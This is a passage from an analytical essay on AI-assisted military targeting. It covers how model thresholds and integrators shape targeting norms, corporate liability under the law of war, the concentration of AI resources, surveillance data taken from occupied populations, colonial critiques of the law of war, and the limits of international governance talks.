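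The rule for handling disagreement between models is itself a choice of norm. Suppose two models each flag 90% of military buildings and wrongly flag 10% of civilian ones, and their errors are independent. In a town with 50 military and 950 civilian buildings, a commander who accepts a target when *either* model flags it gets a list of about 50 military buildings and 180 civilian ones. A commander who requires *both* gets about 40 military buildings and 10 civilian ones. Real models often learn from similar data and make the same mistakes, so requiring both would help less. Still, the choice between "either" and "both" could matter more than the choice between a French and an American supplier. If an alliance leaves that choice to each duty officer, officers under pressure to find targets will tend to follow whichever model flags the target.

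### The integrator's position

The integrator has to build that rule into the platform, along with the menus, data connections and permissions that determine which country sees what. In *Integrators at War* (2025), Dennis Müller, Maurice Chiodo and Mitja Sienknecht call integrators an important but neglected group. They write about decisions on whether to go to war, but their argument also applies to targeting. Developers and military users have different knowledge and norms, and the integrator has to understand both groups well enough to connect them. If it misunderstands either, a developer's warning that a model performs badly in snow may never reach the officer using it in winter.

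The Anthropic dispute illustrates how much information the integrator holds about a model's military use. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. If the official's account of the Maduro raid is right, an Anthropic executive who wanted to know whether Claude had played a part had to ask Palantir, the integrator. An integrator is also harder to replace than a developer. NATO can replace Mistral's model with Meta's and keep the platform, but replacing the platform would mean reconnecting the data and retraining the staff. As models become easier to exchange, any one developer can insist on less, and the lasting norms depend more on the integrator's defaults.

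NATO and its members can specify the norms they want, so Palantir does not choose them alone. But a specification rarely covers every setting, and the integrator's engineers will choose the rest. When Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the outdated records behind the Minab strike, it may well have been correct under its contract. An alliance that wants someone to be responsible for outdated records therefore has to name that party in the contract.

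### What the law requires of companies

Most of the law of war binds states and armed groups. The state must verify a target and review a new weapon, and it can't transfer those duties to a supplier. But the ICRC has long held that the law also binds company managers and staff whose work is closely linked to an armed conflict. They can be prosecuted for war crimes, including for helping others commit them.

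The classic precedent is from 1946, when a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that had supplied Zyklon B gas to concentration camps. The owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy were hanged because the court found they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the sales. A targeting platform has many lawful uses, so a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that its supplier knew of an unlawful one. But influence is still relevant. An engineer who lowers a threshold at a commander's request, knowing that the new lists are full of civilians, is in a worse position than a developer who trained a general-purpose model two years earlier and cannot see how anyone uses it.

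How much a helper must know or intend is disputed. The UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda generally required only knowledge that the help would assist the crime. The International Criminal Court's statute refers to acting "for the purpose of" facilitating it, which would exclude most suppliers who only want to be paid. Under either test, a company can benefit from not asking questions. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding, companies should instead investigate the harm their products may contribute to and, in wartime, also respect the law of war.

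A clause allowing "any lawful use" makes that investigation harder if the supplier also cannot see what the customer does. One remedy is to place the company's engineers with the military, as OpenAI's agreement reportedly does. They would see more and could report problems early. But a civilian engineer who adjusts software for a particular attack may be taking a direct part in hostilities, and the enemy could then lawfully target him.

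## How do states and peoples that do not build these systems lose influence?

Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, the Pentagon could drop its supplier, and a Dutch officer could keep Dutch aircraft out of a strike. Most governments have no comparable control over a targeting system, and the people it monitors have even less. They lose influence in several ways, some far better documented than others.

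### Where the models, chips and suppliers are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Of these, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from Europe. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. People choose the entries by hand, and a model with authors in two countries can count twice, so these figures are only a rough guide.

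Computing power is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

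The two fastest-growing arms companies in 2025 were American firms that specialise in AI. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reports that arms revenues rose by 115% at Anduril, which makes autonomous drones, and by 67% at Palantir. Both entered SIPRI's list of the 100 largest arms producers for the first time. Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026) reports from the same data that the 38 American companies on the list earned $352 billion of the $766 billion total. Companies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East earned nearly all the rest, and those in Africa and Latin America earned almost none. These figures cover every kind of weapon and military service, so they are only weak evidence of who supplies military AI.

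Wealth alone does not determine which states build these systems and which buy them. Israel reportedly built Lavender itself, while NATO, whose members include some of the world's richest countries, bought Maven from Palantir. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that Britain, France, India and Japan lack the resources to train and run the most advanced models on their own.

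An army can stockpile imported shells, but a foreign supplier can cut off its access to an AI model. Steckler and Winter-Levy call this danger mostly theoretical for now, though the Trump administration has already tied access to American AI to unrelated trade demands. A government that fears losing access will presumably be less willing to insist on its own definition of "fighter". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, reduce the danger, but the best of them usually lag behind the best closed models.

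### What a buyer can check

Buyers also have trouble finding out what they have bought. Developers released 80 of the 95 models Stanford counted without their training code, and the most capable models tend to be the least transparent. At a workshop for SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, some government representatives said they would never buy a military system without access to its training data. SIPRI could not tell how many other governments would insist on such access. Since many military systems are built on general models from private companies, the supplier may not have the data either.

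A ministry can still test a closed system from outside. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that the system mistakes fewer than one in a hundred local civilians for fighters. About 300 randomly chosen cases without an error would be enough, because a system with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors in 299 cases (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). Testing ten ethnic or linguistic groups separately would take about 3,000 cases.

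A small country can run such tests if it has realistic examples, but some are scarce everywhere. SIPRI notes that people seldom surrender in front of a camera, so a dataset may contain few examples of it. Gestures of surrender also differ between cultures. The workshop discussed a weapon that recognised surrender only when people held their arms above their heads. If a test included no other gesture, the weapon could pass and still kill people who were trying to surrender in another way.

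A buyer that finds a fault but cannot retrain the model has to persuade the supplier to fix it, restrict the system's use or return it. SIPRI advises governments to hire specialists in bias and to check for it routinely when buying and reviewing weapons. A dozen such specialists would cost a tiny fraction of what it takes to build a leading model, so a lack of this expertise is probably the easiest disadvantage to reduce.

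### Data from people who did not offer it

When Israeli military intelligence began adapting chatbots after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it found that existing language models could handle formal written Arabic but not spoken dialects. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the army's Unit 8200 has been training a large language model on millions of intercepted conversations in spoken Arabic. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and an officer who presented himself as the project's leader had described it in a public lecture in 2024. One source said the training material amounted to 100 billion words.

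Most of the speakers were not suspected of anything. One source said that a call telling someone to come outside the school because their lift has arrived has no intelligence value, but that for training a model "it's gold". At the time of the report, it was unclear whether the army had deployed the model. The army already used smaller models, which the sources said picked out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or used words that suggested "troublemaking". The army did not answer specific questions, but said that professionals oversee any use of technology through a rigorous process that ensures the greatest possible accuracy.

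The Israeli sources themselves thought the number of arrests the software made possible in the West Bank was a more pressing issue than its accuracy, and Palestinians there may agree. One source described a commander who simply wanted a hundred arrests a month. A model that understood every word of the dialect could help him reach that number.

To reduce errors, SIPRI recommends training data that reflects local dialects, families and religious minorities, but collecting it can require more surveillance of those people. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposes a right for people to refuse the use of their personal data in military targeting systems. An army at war is unlikely to ask the other side's civilians for permission, so the right would have to work mainly through rules on what data an army or its suppliers may store.

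Suppliers have occasionally restricted a military's use of their technology. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* reproduces reporting that Unit 8200 had kept a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Three sources from the unit said that the archive had helped to prepare deadly airstrikes. In September 2025, Microsoft cut the unit off from some of its services. The people on the recordings had no say in the storage, and the American company took their interests into account only after journalists had embarrassed it.

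Ukraine has much more control over its data. In March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies access to millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Partners may train models on the material but may not take the videos away. Steckler and Winter-Levy explain that partners therefore have to return, because the war keeps producing new data and a model trained on last year's drones soon goes out of date. A single centre in the defence ministry controls access and can withdraw it.

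Writers often describe the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as laboratories. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025), a German organisation, headed its chapter on Gaza "A War Lab for the Future". Ukraine's government chose to trade its data for help in its own defence, while the army that governs or bombs Palestinians took their data without their consent. But Ukraine's bargaining power belongs to the state. A woman filmed by a drone in Kherson has no more control over the footage than a Palestinian has over a phone call that went into a language model.

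### Too little data

Other people lose out because developers have little data about them. In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him without having an Arabic-speaking officer read the post, and questioned him for hours before they realised the mistake.

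Errors of this kind may go unnoticed. SIPRI gives the example of a system that uses phone activity to detect civilians and so overlooks people who have no phone. Suppose its developers calibrated it for a city with eight active phones for every ten people. In a village with only two phones for every ten people, the system would still report ten people when it picked up eight phones around a house, though the true number would be about forty. Ten is a plausible number, so an officer would have no reason to question it.

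War can also make data out of date. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. In a district of 1,000 people, a planner using the old figure would expect 160 disabled residents when there might be 300, and could badly overestimate how many people would be able to leave after a warning.

### People who label but do not choose the labels

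In 2019 the Intercept reported that Google, then a contractor on Project Maven, had obtained labelled images through the crowd-work company Figure Eight. Workers marked objects in pictures, apparently without knowing that the results would help train a military system, and some earned as little as a dollar an hour.

Higher pay would have been fairer to the data labellers, but it would not have given them any influence over the categories. SIPRI is concerned that software could mistake men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, for enemy fighters. A labeller who grew up with such celebrations might recognise one at once, but if the instructions offer only "armed" and "unarmed", the correct label is "armed". The labeller can't record the celebration because the person who wrote the instructions has already decided that the occasion doesn't matter.

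Ukraine's drone footage is different here too, because it is annotated by operators with combat experience, who can recognize a disguised rocket launcher. But they belong to one side in the war, and their labels will reflect what that side needs to find. SIPRI suggests more diverse teams, including cultural advisers who know the place where a force will use the system, but warns that including them can become merely symbolic if they have no power to change anything.

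### How practice can become law

States that use these systems can also influence customary law without negotiating a treaty. In 1969 the International Court of Justice said that a treaty rule might come to bind states outside the treaty quite quickly if participation was wide and included the states "whose interests were specially affected".

The United States argued in 2006 that, in the law of war, "specially affected" states are those with a "distinctive history of participation" in armed conflict. On that view, the few states whose armies have long experience of AI targeting would count for more than the countries they bomb. But "specially affected" can equally support the opposite conclusion, because a country whose towns lie under foreign drones is specially affected by the rules on drones even if it owns none. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has made a similar case for poorer states.

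The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, considered the idea when it restated how customary international law forms. A UN record shows that its members disagreed. Dire Tladi of South Africa objected to the idea, but another member found nothing particularly problematic in it. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) keeps the idea but specifies in the commentary that it does not refer to how powerful a state is.

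Under the same conclusions, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may also be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Suppose an air force announced that a score of 90% from its software was always enough to justify an attack. If other governments knew this and did not object for ten years, the air force's lawyers could start to cite their silence. A foreign ministry whose three international lawyers also handle fisheries and borders might easily miss the announcement.

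The condition gives weaker states some protection, and so does secrecy. According to the Commission's commentary, practice has to be known to other states before it can contribute to custom, so a classified threshold cannot help create a rule that binds them. A state can also exempt itself from an emerging rule by objecting clearly while the rule is forming and continuing to object. This is one of the few forms of influence here that require almost no money.

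Practice can change expectations long before it changes the law. *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode, 2023) examines targeted killing by drone and human control over weapons. Bode accepts that these practices are not customary international law, because they are neither uniform nor backed by a consistent statement of what the law is. But armies repeat them, often out of public view, until they seem normal, and this affects what people consider appropriate. Weaker states cannot object to practices they don't know about.

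Such routines may eventually influence how courts rule. A judge who wants to know how a reasonable commander treats a machine's score will probably hear from officers who have used such scores, and nearly all of them will come from a few armies. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection may gradually fall as armies accept limited human judgement and substitute probabilities for it. New vocabulary can contribute to this decline. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, cautions against terms such as "unintended engagements". The phrase suggests a technical fault, when the legal question may be whether someone failed to check the target.

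But the law can also demand more of states that have these systems. It requires feasible precautions, and more is feasible for an army with satellites and fast software than for one with only binoculars. Victims of an AI-assisted strike could argue that the attacker's own tools would have shown that families were in the building, but they would first have to find out what the attacker saw on the screen.

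### The colonial critique

European lawyers once said openly that the law of war did not protect everyone. Britain's 1914 *Manual of Military Law* told officers that its rules "apply only to warfare between civilized nations". At the 1899 Hague peace conference, British delegate John Ardagh defended bullets that expand inside the body by claiming that a "savage" would keep charging after an ordinary bullet passed through him. The conference's declaration against such bullets bound its parties only in wars with one another, and colonised peoples could not join it.

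Frédéric Mégret, a legal scholar, argued in 2006 that this exclusion was not an oversight. In his account, nineteenth-century lawyers defined civilised warfare partly by contrasting it with the warfare of "savages", and later categories such as "unlawful combatant" repeat the pattern. Antony Anghie, a historian of international law, goes back to Vitoria, the Spanish theologian who forbade the intentional killing of the innocent. Vitoria recognised that indigenous Americans had reason and owned their land. He also held that everyone has a right to travel and trade, so Spain could have a just cause for war if indigenous Americans resisted Spaniards who came to do either. The rule applied equally to both peoples, but only the Spaniards had sailed to the other's land.

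Helen Kinsella's *The Image Before the Weapon* (2011) is the most relevant of these works to targeting software. She argues that ideas about gender and civilisation shaped the line between combatant and civilian, with women and children as the model of innocence. This leaves men under suspicion. The Israeli officer who reportedly spent twenty seconds on each target, confirming that it was a man, relied on the same idea.

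*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, extended this kind of criticism to AI. It compares colonial extraction with low-paid labelling work, companies' testing of products in countries with weak safeguards, and rich countries' dominance of the debate on AI rules. One example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, which worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before it became notorious in the West. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. The paper is not about targeting. Its comparison closely fits a model trained on the phone calls of an occupied population, but hardly fits Ukraine's deal with its allies.

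Defenders of the law of war have a good reply to the historical argument: formerly colonised peoples helped to rewrite that law. Newly independent states formed a large bloc at the Geneva conference that drafted the two Additional Protocols between 1974 and 1977, and liberation movements such as the African National Congress attended without a vote. The bloc won a clause that treats wars against colonial domination, foreign occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts, which brings fuller protection. The clause passed by 87 votes to 1, with Israel against and eleven states abstaining, including the United States and Britain. The same treaty contains the written presumption that a person is a civilian, so a government that relies on that presumption today is not simply borrowing a European rule.

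Weaker states have also used this law against stronger ones. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and won in 1986. The court found, among other things, that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by giving the rebels a manual on guerrilla warfare. The United States withdrew from the case before the judgment. It later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance and never paid compensation, but lawyers still cite the judgment as authoritative.

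A rule with colonial origins isn't necessarily unfair now, and the rules of 1977 are in several ways fairer than those they replaced. A delegate from Tanzania could read a draft article in Geneva and propose an amendment. But armies now settle the details in confidence thresholds and labelling guides, and nobody circulates drafts of those. A state with an equal vote on a treaty's wording can therefore have no influence over how software applies it.

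### Does "built by the powerful" mean "favours the powerful"?

Systems built by powerful states may be biased in favour of those states, and some evidence from civilian AI supports this. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many produced far more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from China reversed this pattern for East Asian faces, with low rates of false matches. The difference probably came from the faces each developer had available for training.

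Research on bias in military AI is still limited. In the presentation *Gender bias and military applications of AI*, Bode (2024) quoted an earlier observation that evidence of bias is easy to find in civilian AI but that less research exists on military uses. *Artificial Intelligence, Warfare, and Bias*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also describes this research as being in its early stages. SIPRI's report, the most detailed legal study among these, draws on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where fifteen experts discussed hypothetical cases. It explains convincingly how prepaid phones or an unfamiliar religious ceremony could mislead a system. It does not measure how often any fielded system makes such mistakes, which outsiders could hardly do while the systems are secret.

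The word "bias" also leaves out part of the problem, because SIPRI limits it to *unintentional* unfairness. Under that definition, a developer's data is biased if it happens to make young men with rifles look like fighters. But a commander's decision to count every such man as a fighter is a policy, which better data will not correct. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) takes a wider view of bias that includes how people program with data and rely on it, so it covers more of these choices.

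A poor translation got the building worker arrested, but accurate recognition can be dangerous too. Software that identifies every face in a village equally well would make fewer mistakes about bystanders, but it would also make it easier to find a dissident. Palestinians in the West Bank are among the people an army has the most data about, and that has not given them more influence over that army.

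In the tests of language models, too, a model's country of origin did not reliably predict which country it favoured. Those models were not targeting systems, but the results are evidence against assuming that every American or Chinese product favours its maker's country.

Finally, a weak state and the people who live in it can have opposite interests. In January 2022 Ethiopia killed at least 57 of its own civilians in a drone strike on a camp for displaced people in Tigray. Human Rights Watch identified the remains of a Turkish-made guided bomb. If Ethiopia's army had also been able to inspect and retrain an imported targeting system, it would have gained influence over the supplier, but the people in the camp would have gained none.

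## Can a shared legal minimum settle the question?

Deliberately bombing a camp for displaced people is unlawful for Ethiopia, Turkey and every other state, whoever controls the software. Under one proposal for military AI, developers would build every system to follow the rules that nearly all states have already accepted, such as this one. Each state would choose the remaining settings itself, including how sure its analysts must be that someone is a fighter.

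A shared legal minimum is attractive because it could be adopted without first settling moral disagreements. A supplier could build the same minimum rules into every copy of the system it sold. Even a small state too weak to renegotiate its contract would get those rules, and they would also cover the people its drones fly over.

### The case for a minimum

All 196 parties to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, including the United States, Israel and Iran, have already accepted that nobody may attack a working hospital or kill a soldier who has surrendered. Proportionality is not in those conventions, but the United States accepts it as customary law, so a shared minimum could include it. But governments accepted these rules, not the people they govern. About sixty states negotiated the conventions, at a time when European empires still ruled most of Africa.

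For cases that no treaty covers, lawyers turn to the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat at the 1899 Hague peace conference. The clause broke a deadlock there between large and small states over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Under the modern version in Additional Protocol I, people in cases not covered by treaties remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A supplier therefore can't argue that targeting software is free of legal limits because no treaty mentions it.

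The clause's effect beyond this is disputed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology, but did not rule that using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful. Russia argued in the same case that later treaties had made the clause redundant. Public conscience is also hard to measure. Campaigners cite polls showing opposition to autonomous weapons, but an ICRC poll in Nigeria found that a majority accepted torture.

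The philosophical argument comes from John Rawls, who asked how people with different religions and moralities could share fair political institutions. His answer, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), was an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for different reasons, drawn from their own outlooks. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers need principles that people who disagree about morality can still accept as fair, and that they can find these without finding the true moral theory. Human rights are one candidate, because thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all found grounds for them.

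Gabriel was writing about AI in general. In war, an overlapping consensus can support a list of things a system must not do, but it cannot justify everything the list leaves out. A Quaker and a general can both accept that software must never recommend an attack on a hospital, and the major ethical traditions overlap on a few such bans. But the Quaker does not accept that a barracks full of sleeping conscripts is a fair target, and McMahan would not allow an invading army to attack it.

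Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the power to do better. Support for the law of war looks like a mixture of the two. Many people sincerely believe that killing prisoners is wrong, but many of the ICRC's respondents also thought, as parties to a truce would, that one side's violations excuse the other's. Five European states left the landmine treaty when they felt more threatened by Russia. If support for a rule depends on the balance of power, a developer cannot count on that support lasting as long as the software.

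### What the software would have to do

Under the 1949 conventions, a hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, and normally only after the attacker has given a warning and time to comply. A system built to the legal minimum would keep every known hospital off its target list. To override this, an officer would have to enter the evidence of misuse and the time of the warning, and a lawyer would then review the case. The system would also stop targeting anyone it detected surrendering or lying badly wounded, and alert the crew. It would have no category for targets chosen to frighten civilians, such as the "power targets" that Israel's Gospel system reportedly lists.

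These rules are simple, but armies still break them. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list and mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. Everyone in the chain of command would have agreed that hospitals are protected. Software that rejected the hospital's coordinates might have saved the people inside.

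The minimum would have less effect on targets that serve both civilians and armies. In Drinkall's ninety simulated wars, removing the hospital, the refugee camp and the other civilian targets from the menu would have prevented about 176 strikes. About 1,470 strikes on ports, power stations and other shared targets would have remained, and while some of those strikes were lawful, others probably were not.

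A shared minimum also wouldn't settle the earlier example of a strike on an armed group's command post, where the count of expected civilian deaths ran from 0 to 12 depending on the reading of the law. The rule protecting people who surrender doesn't apply, because nobody in the building has surrendered. Six patients in a clinic will die because the strike cuts off its power, but the rule about hospitals doesn't apply either, because the clinic is not the target. Proportionality does apply, but the planners would still have to decide whose deaths count and how many are too many. A force that flags people at 0.5 and one that flags them at 0.99 could both truthfully say that their systems met the minimum.

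### What states have agreed about military AI

Since 2023 governments have produced several documents specifically on military AI. The table shows how far each one reaches.

| Process | Who took part or signed | Covers decision support? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China, India or Russia | Yes | No |
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 signed, including the US and China | Yes | No |
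| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 signed, including the US but not China | Yes | No |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 attending states signed, without the US or China | Yes | No |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024–2026 | 171 states supported the latest in committee | Yes | No |
| Geneva exchanges, June 2026 | Open to all; the US and Israel did not take part | Yes | No agreed text |
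| Autonomous weapons talks, November 2026 | 128 parties to a weapons convention | No | To be decided by 2028 |

Under the Political Declaration, states should review the legality of military AI, put senior officials in charge of its most consequential uses, test it, reduce unintended bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible duties for managing a system, but they are compatible with almost any targeting policy. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before other states endorsed the text. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, although many like-minded states supported it.

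The Netherlands started the REAIM ("responsible AI in the military domain") summits to bring companies and researchers into the discussion and extend it beyond autonomous weapons. It did not invite Russia, because of the invasion of Ukraine. Israel attended the first summit but did not sign the resulting document. Support fell from about sixty signatures at each of the first two summits to thirty-five at the third, which adopted a list of twenty principles. Kenya will host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027.

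The UN has reached more states. In December 2024, the General Assembly affirmed in its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. That would cover the choice of training data as well as the final strike. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it opposed the follow-up resolution along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation objected that the new text risked leading to a system of global governance.

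That second resolution set up three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole. Participants discussed Maven and other decision-support systems. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. States could not agree on any of them. Most of the large technology companies in the field stayed away or did not speak. The programme gave a single hour to existing and proposed rules, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026).

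On 30 October a General Assembly committee adopted the third annual resolution on military AI with the support of 171 states. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the text provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. So the widest agreement on military AI, which covers decision support, is that existing law applies and that states should continue their discussions.

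### A night of negotiation in Geneva

The talks most likely to produce binding rules are about autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining these weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards treaty talks. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

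Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and decide later whether it will be binding. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty.

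Even a strong treaty from these talks would probably not cover decision support, because a system that needs an officer to approve each strike does not count as an autonomous weapon, however quickly the officer approves. A treaty could therefore give armies a reason to add a hurried human approval to a system that would otherwise be unlawful.

### Where governments stand

The United States accepts that the law of war applies to AI but resists new binding rules. It promoted voluntary commitments among states under Joe Biden. Under Donald Trump it has also opposed most UN discussion of the subject, although in November it still preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. It has not withdrawn completely from UN work on it. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR's new centre on AI and security received money from all five major nuclear powers,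 including the United States.

China signed at the first REAIM summit but not at the second or third. It voted for the 2025 UN resolution, attended the June exchanges and supports a new UN process. It also says it wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 working paper it proposed banning only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that kill indiscriminately. A system with an off switch might fall outside that ban, so the treaty would restrict China's own army very little.

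India did not endorse the Political Declaration or the documents from the first two REAIM summits, and it has called a binding treaty on autonomous weapons premature. It wants that debate to stay in the weapons convention, where it has a veto. The Indian armed forces published their own framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in 2024. India's approach fits the proposal's allowance for national choice much better than its shared legal minimum.

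Latin American and Caribbean governments have been among the strongest supporters of a treaty. More than thirty of them called for one at a meeting in Costa Rica in 2023, and West African states did the same in Freetown in 2024. But African positions vary. Liberia, Malawi and Morocco endorsed the American declaration, Kenya helped to organise the Seoul summit, and Burundi voted with the United States and Russia against the 2025 resolution. Most of these regional statements concern autonomous weapons, so they don't show what these governments would accept for targeting software that a person uses.

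### The same words, different strikes

The Seoul document calls for appropriate human involvement in the use of force. An army could sign it and decide that twenty seconds per target is appropriate, while its ally requires an hour. Even the rule on hospitals leaves room for disagreement. When Israeli troops raided al-Shifa hospital in Gaza in November 2023, Israel said that Hamas ran a command centre underneath, and Hamas and the hospital's staff denied it. Both sides appealed to the same rule, but its wording did not specify how much evidence a planner would need.

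Defenders of the minimum can reply that a rule can settle many cases even if it is unclear in others. The Kunduz hospital was a clear case. A buyer would not need to resolve any dispute among lawyers to reject the small language models that approved hospital strikes in WARBENCH. Shared wording also lets one government criticise another by a standard that both have accepted.

This reply is right about the easy cases, but it also shows how limited the minimum is. States disagree mostly over matters such as financiers, later deaths and doubt, and agreeing on the general rule doesn't reduce that disagreement. If a government says its system "complies with international humanitarian law", it has said very little about whom the system flags.

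### From floor to ceiling

A legal minimum can also become the most that any supplier offers. If every army will buy a system that meets the basic rules, a supplier that adds stricter ones makes its product slower or more expensive without gaining sales. A buyer can even forbid stricter rules, as the Pentagon did when it demanded Claude "for all lawful uses", which made the law the strictest limit a supplier could set.

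What a shared minimum covers also depends on which body of law it draws on. Joris and colleagues observed that the official sessions in Geneva dealt overwhelmingly with the law of war, and that delegates treated data as a neutral technical input. Under human rights law, an agency needs a legal basis even to collect people's conversations or face scans. A minimum made only of rules on attacks would place no limit on a model trained on millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls, as long as the strikes it supported were lawful. In *Time to address the human rights implications of AI*, Privacy International goes beyond a minimum and calls on states to stop using AI for the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until they have agreed on international rules and safeguards.

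The law was meant to set a minimum, so it does not stop a force or a supplier from adopting stricter limits. The Geneva Conventions let states agree among themselves on more protection but not on less, and the Martens Clause is meant to prevent anyone from treating an action as permitted merely because no treaty forbids it. Armies also routinely adopt rules of engagement stricter than the law. But commercial pressure and contract terms can keep forces and suppliers from doing more than the law requires, and the Martens Clause is too vague to override a contract.

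A moratorium would avoid this problem, since suppliers would have no minimum to settle on. But states took more than ten years of talks to agree to "elaborate" a text on a narrower subject. The armies most willing to stop in the meantime would probably be those already most careful about civilians.

### Who gets to write the minimum?

At the November talks, any single state could remove a word that most of the others wanted. This consensus rule favors the states that already have the software, even though it gives Panama the same veto as Russia, because a veto only helps to preserve the existing situation. The summits exclude people in a different way. At the June exchanges, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. Russia has its own interests at stake, but the Netherlands did choose whom to invite.

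Civilian AI has a similar imbalance. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, were not represented in seven major initiatives on AI governance. States also need enough diplomats to attend every meeting, and Just Security warns that even large states struggle to keep up with so many overlapping processes. Funding matters too. Afina (2024), in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, a report on regional consultations, lists seven European governments, South Korea and Microsoft as funders of the UNIDIR programme that produced it. No African, Latin American or Middle Eastern government is on the list, though this doesn't show that the funders shaped the findings.

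The General Assembly is the best answer to this objection, because each state has one vote there and no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a majority that the United States and Russia could not have prevented. But the Assembly cannot make binding law on military AI by vote. Consensus also has defenders outside the great powers. Just Security points out that many governments see it as protection against rules that would harm their security, and that offering consensus might bring the United States and Russia into a new UN process.

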